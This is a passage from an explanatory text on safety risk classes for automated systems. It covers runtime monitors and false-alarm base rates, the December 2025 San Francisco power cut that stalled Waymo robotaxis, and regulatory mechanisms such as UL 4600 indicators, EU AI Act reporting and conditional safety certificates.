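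The drawback is that many systems end up in the top class. If carmakers ignored exposure, every fatal and uncontrollable hazard would need class D, including one that arises only while someone is towing the car. Engineers would then have less time for the hazards that people meet every day. The problem is worse for general-purpose language models, because almost any of them could contribute to a death in some conversation. If the top class contained all of them, it would no longer help regulators decide which to examine first.

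Worst-case grading is therefore most convincing for systems with a limited set of actions, such as lifts and landing aids. For general-purpose models, it becomes more useful when the company limits what the model can do. If a model has no internet access and cannot run programs, the worst case is much narrower, and a risk class based on it can stay fixed as long as those limits remain in place.

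## What can be done about edge cases once a system is in service?

A risk class that depends on operating limits is valid only while the system stays within them, so something has to check the limits during operation. A runtime monitor is a component that does this. For the landing aid, it could work as follows:

1. It reads the current value of each operating parameter. The aircraft's instruments supply altitude and time of day, but software has to estimate visibility from weather reports or the camera image.
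2. It compares each value with the range in the operational design domain (ODD), including any range that depends on another parameter.
3. If a value stays out of range for longer than a set time, it triggers a response, such as warning the pilot or switching off the guidance.

Engineers set the alarm to sound before the system reaches its true limit, because measurements are uncertain and people need time to react. Suppose the aid needs 5 km of visibility, and the estimate can be wrong by 1 km. If visibility can fall by 1 km a minute and the pilot needs 30 seconds to take over, the alarm should sound when estimated visibility falls to 6.5 km.

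This kind of monitor covers only the listed parameters, so it would not detect snow on the runway if nobody had listed snow. Developers can therefore add a detector for unfamiliar inputs and a check on the outputs. The output check could flag an estimated runway position that jumps 50 metres between two images, since such a jump is wrong whatever the cause.

### Why most alarms about rare conditions are false

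A monitor can miss an extreme condition or raise a false alarm in an ordinary one. Suppose one input in 100,000 is extreme, and the monitor detects 90% of these inputs but flags 1% of ordinary ones. Out of 10 million inputs, 100 are extreme. The monitor detects 90 of them, misses 10 and raises 99,999 false alarms, or about 1,000 for every extreme input.

In general, if p is the share of extreme inputs, d the share of them that the monitor catches and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are genuine is

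pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here, only 0.09% of alarms are genuine. Catching every extreme input would raise that share only to 0.1%, because the false alarms come from the far more numerous ordinary inputs. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%. At 1%, a camera that takes ten images a second would trigger a false alarm every ten seconds.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several checks to agree. The table assumes that the checks make their errors independently.

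| Checks that must agree | Extreme inputs caught | Extreme inputs missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 81 | 19 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 73 | 27 | 10 |

With three checks, most alarms are genuine, but the monitor misses nearly three times as many extreme inputs. Real checks are also less independent than in this example. Glare that causes an error in one image will probably cause one in the next, so three consecutive images provide much less evidence than three different sensors.

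The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the system responds to them. With one check, about one alarm in 1,100 is genuine, so responding to all of them is worthwhile only if a genuine alarm prevents at least 1,100 times as much harm as a false one causes. Slowing down slightly might meet that condition, but emergency braking on a motorway probably would not. Asking a person also seems to do little harm when the alarm is false, provided somebody is free to answer.

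### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

A fallback is what a system does when it cannot continue normally. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But sometimes a car asks remote staff to confirm that it may proceed and waits for the answer.

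The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but requests for confirmation arrived faster than staff could answer them. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account, drawing on police, fire and emergency dispatch records. The table combines the two accounts.

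| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | First failures of traffic signals |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to depots because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
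| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time driving in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the CPUC's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the rest. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

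Such a backlog forms when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If each request took 30 seconds, they could answer 140 a minute. At 130 requests a minute, most cars would get an answer quickly. If requests rose by less than a quarter, to 160 a minute, the queue would grow by 20 cars a minute, and after 20 minutes 400 cars would be standing still and blocking streets.

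Waiting for advice is a sensible fallback for one car at a junction, but it becomes dangerous when hundreds of cars do it at once. Testing a single car cannot reproduce that condition. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a street could require moving them in the right order. That is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

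The emergency hotline became overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. This weakness was known before December, because the hotline had also failed during a smaller emergency on June 8, 2025, when five calls brought no effective response and the mayor had to text the company.

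The city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport. The true number of incidents was probably higher, because staff put emergency work before record-keeping. But the power cut caused much of that day's disruption, and the large majority of calls to 911 were not about driverless cars.

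### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo can now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives its cars more context at dark signals. The company's product director told a city hearing in March 2026 that cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" in such cases (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This addresses the cause of the backlog, though it removes a human check at those junctions.

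That check has its own weaknesses. Waymo and other companies say their software can reject bad advice from remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, questions this because a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it the wrong answer. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to pull over if they cannot reach remote staff in time. An earthquake that disabled the mobile network could make a whole fleet pull over at once, perhaps on an evacuation route.

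Waymo also added a runtime monitor for the fleet, an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It partly avoids the base-rate problem. One request is weak evidence of a power cut, since a single signal may have failed or the software may have misread it, but fifty requests from one district within ten minutes are strong evidence because independent errors would almost never coincide like that. The alert cannot help with a condition that affects only one car.

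The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, was already working on new rules when the power went out, and it adopted them in April 2026. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local officials can also declare an emergency zone electronically, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. The first rule would have helped the dispatchers who were on hold. The second is harder to follow in a traffic jam, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot leave.

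In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, called for backup remote operations to be mandatory. San Francisco went further and asked for emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises to test them. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's rulemaking needed to address.

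The changes have not ended mass stoppages. On July 4, 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco's Presidio district, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The traffic lights had not failed, so the incident did not test the power-cut update. After the stoppage, Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

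### How evidence from service changes permission to operate

Responses to a failure in service include correcting the software and restricting what the system may do. The table compares several mechanisms that connect evidence from service to one of these responses.

| Mechanism | Who acts | Trigger | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower ODD (California) | DMV | Risk to public safety | Days |
| Safety performance indicators (UL 4600) | Company | A measured value crosses a threshold | Set by the company |
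| Crash reports (US) | Company | A serious crash | Five days |
| Serious incident reports (EU AI Act) | Provider, then national authority | Death, serious harm or certain other damage | At most 15 days, or 10 after a death; the authority then has 7 |
| Predetermined change control plan (US medical devices) | Manufacturer | A planned change passes agreed tests | No new application needed |

Narrowing the ODD is the fastest way for a regulator to reduce a known risk. The DMV's new rules let it limit how many cars a company runs, and where, how fast and in what weather they drive. Its order barring Waymo from freeways took effect within six days of the incident that prompted it. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates that incident to November 5. The order keeps Waymo's cars out of closed freeway lanes for as long as it lasts.

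Deciding when to lift a restriction is harder. If Waymo's cars handled 1,000 lane closures correctly in a demonstration, their failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three. A fleet that met 100 closures a day could then make up to about two wrong entries a week.

Evidence from service can also fail to reach the agency that makes the next decision. The DMV approved a large expansion of Waymo's ODD on November 21, 2025, a month before the power cut, but the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) still had to approve the company's passenger safety plan for the new areas. San Diego's transit agency objected, citing the power cut and warning that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks. In the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff ruled the objection out of scope because road safety belongs to the DMV. They asked Waymo how it protects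 passengers during major disruptions and judged the answer responsive. They approved the expansion on August 14, six weeks after the Presidio jam.

The published description of an ODD may also omit the condition that matters. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal from September, would require more companies to disclose their service area, times of day, road types, weather and speeds. None of these covers whether the traffic lights work or how many requests are waiting for remote staff, so a car stuck at an unlit traffic light in December could have been within all five limits.

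#### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for evaluating autonomous products. A company following it writes a safety case, a structured argument that its product is acceptably safe, and attaches measurable thresholds, called safety performance indicators, to the claims. For example, if the company claims that remote staff answer 99% of requests within 20 seconds, it tracks the answer times. If the share answered in time drops below 99%, the claim is false, and the company has to find out why even if nobody has been hurt.

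Indicators can therefore reveal a problem before it causes a crash, but they also produce false alarms. Suppose a safety case assumes that a fleet illegally passes a school bus once a week on average, and the company investigates whenever it records five or more illegal passes in a week. If the assumption is correct, chance alone would trigger an investigation in about 0.4% of weeks, or about once every five years. A company with 100 such indicators would have a false alarm about every three weeks, which is manageable.

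The evidence that indicators work is mostly indirect. Waymo's engineers found the cause of the school-bus fault while analysing a rise in such events, so counting events helped. But more than six weeks passed between the first known event and the start of the software update. Outsiders can seldom calculate these indicators. All seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene.

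#### Incident reporting and post-market monitoring

US regulators require companies to report serious crashes of automated vehicles within five days. This rule doesn't cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone, which helps explain why federal investigators opened their school-bus inquiry after media reports. California's new rules cover more non-crash events by requiring data on hard braking, system failures and immobilised cars. Since July 1, 2026, California police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech.

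Reports are of limited use to a city that cannot see them. At a hearing in January, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled in the power cut, citing trade secrets (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)). It disclosed the total three weeks later, but the city still did not know where each car had stalled and for how long. Emergency planners need those details to work out which fire stations or bus routes a stalled fleet would block.

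The EU AI Act requires both continuous monitoring and incident reports. The provider of a high-risk system must follow a written plan to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. Once the provider establishes that the system caused, or probably caused, a serious incident, it must report the incident to the national authority within the time limits in the table. The limit is two days for incidents that seriously disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that use the system must also monitor it and suspend it if they see a serious risk.

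These duties leave two gaps for edge cases. They apply only to high-risk systems, so a system in a lower class can fail in rare conditions without triggering them. Near misses do not count as serious incidents, so the authority learns of them only if the provider reports them voluntarily or the authority asks for the monitoring data. The EU has postponed the high-risk requirements until December 2027 at the earliest, so there is no record yet of how well the scheme works.

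#### Changes approved in advance

Correcting a medical device can be slow because a significant change normally needs a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers ask the FDA to approve future changes together with the device. To do this, the manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how they will be made and tested, and their likely benefits and risks.

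Suppose software that finds tumours in scans performs poorly on images from an unusual type of scanner. Under an approved plan, the manufacturer could retrain it on those images, but could release the new version only if it finds at least 90% of the tumours in a separate test set and performs no worse on other scanners.

This shortens the time between finding a weakness and correcting it, and the rule about other scanners guards against the kind of side effect that caused Waymo's school-bus fault. However, a plan covers only changes that someone foresaw. The tests are also weakest where examples are scarce. If the test set contains 20 tumours from the unusual scanner and the software finds 18, it meets the 90% target, but its true detection rate could easily be 75%. The FDA has approved such plans for a range of devices, though approval is little evidence that patients with rare conditions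 fare better.

### Risk classes that change with conditions

All these mechanisms change what a system may do, but its risk class usually stays the same. Conditional safety certificates, which Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp proposed in 2013, are more radical because they let the class itself vary. Engineers approve several safety guarantees in advance and tie each to conditions that the system can check during operation. The software then relies on the strongest guarantee whose conditions hold.

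In the earlier example, a system had 5 dangerous failures per billion hours in ordinary weather and 5,000 in heavy snow, and the limit for the lower class was 10. For a customer with heavy snow 5% of the time, the average rate was far above that limit. Under a conditional class, the system could run in the lower class in ordinary weather but would have to stop in heavy snow. If stopping is safe and the monitor always detects heavy snow, the average falls to about 5.

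The monitor will sometimes fail, however. If it misses 10% of the snowy hours, the average is

0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 0.1 × 5,000 = 29.75

which is still three times the limit. To stay below 10, the monitor can miss at most about 2% of the snowy hours. The class is then only as trustworthy as the monitor, which has to meet strict requirements of its own.

Conditional classes are also harder to audit. With a single class, an inspector checks one set of requirements. If five conditions can each be normal or extreme, there are 32 combinations, and the inspector must check the requirements for each one, as well as the software that switches between classes. Investigators would also need reliable logs to establish which class applied when an accident happened. Engineers can reduce this work by using only two or three classes and assigning every doubtful combination to the strictest.

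Operators also have an incentive to manipulate the switch between classes. A taxi company loses money whenever a stricter class takes its cars off the road, and it usually controls the sensors and thresholds that determine the class. It may even raise a threshold in good faith, because doing so looks like sensible engineering when nearly all alarms are false. The extremes it misses then go unnoticed until one causes an accident. Regulators could fix the thresholds in the permit and compare the company's logs with independent weather or traffic data.

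The objection about timing applies mainly to classes that change after incidents. Suppose a system fails catastrophically once in 100 million hours, and all the copies in use together run for 10 million hours a year. The first failure would occur after ten years on average. Until then the clean record would seem to justify the lower class, and a change after the failure would come too late for the first victims. A class that depends on measured conditions can change before any accident, but only if somebody thought to measure the relevant conditions.

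A regulator could respond to both problems by having restrictions tighten automatically when a monitor or indicator crosses its threshold, and allowing only a person outside the company to relax them. This fits the freeway case, in which Waymo lifted its own restriction in June and its cars were entering closed lanes again by November. It fits the power cut less well, because more cars would have blocked the streets if a stricter class had required them all to stop when the signals failed. The rule would also have to specify where the cars should go, and take effect while the roads were still clear enough for them to get there.
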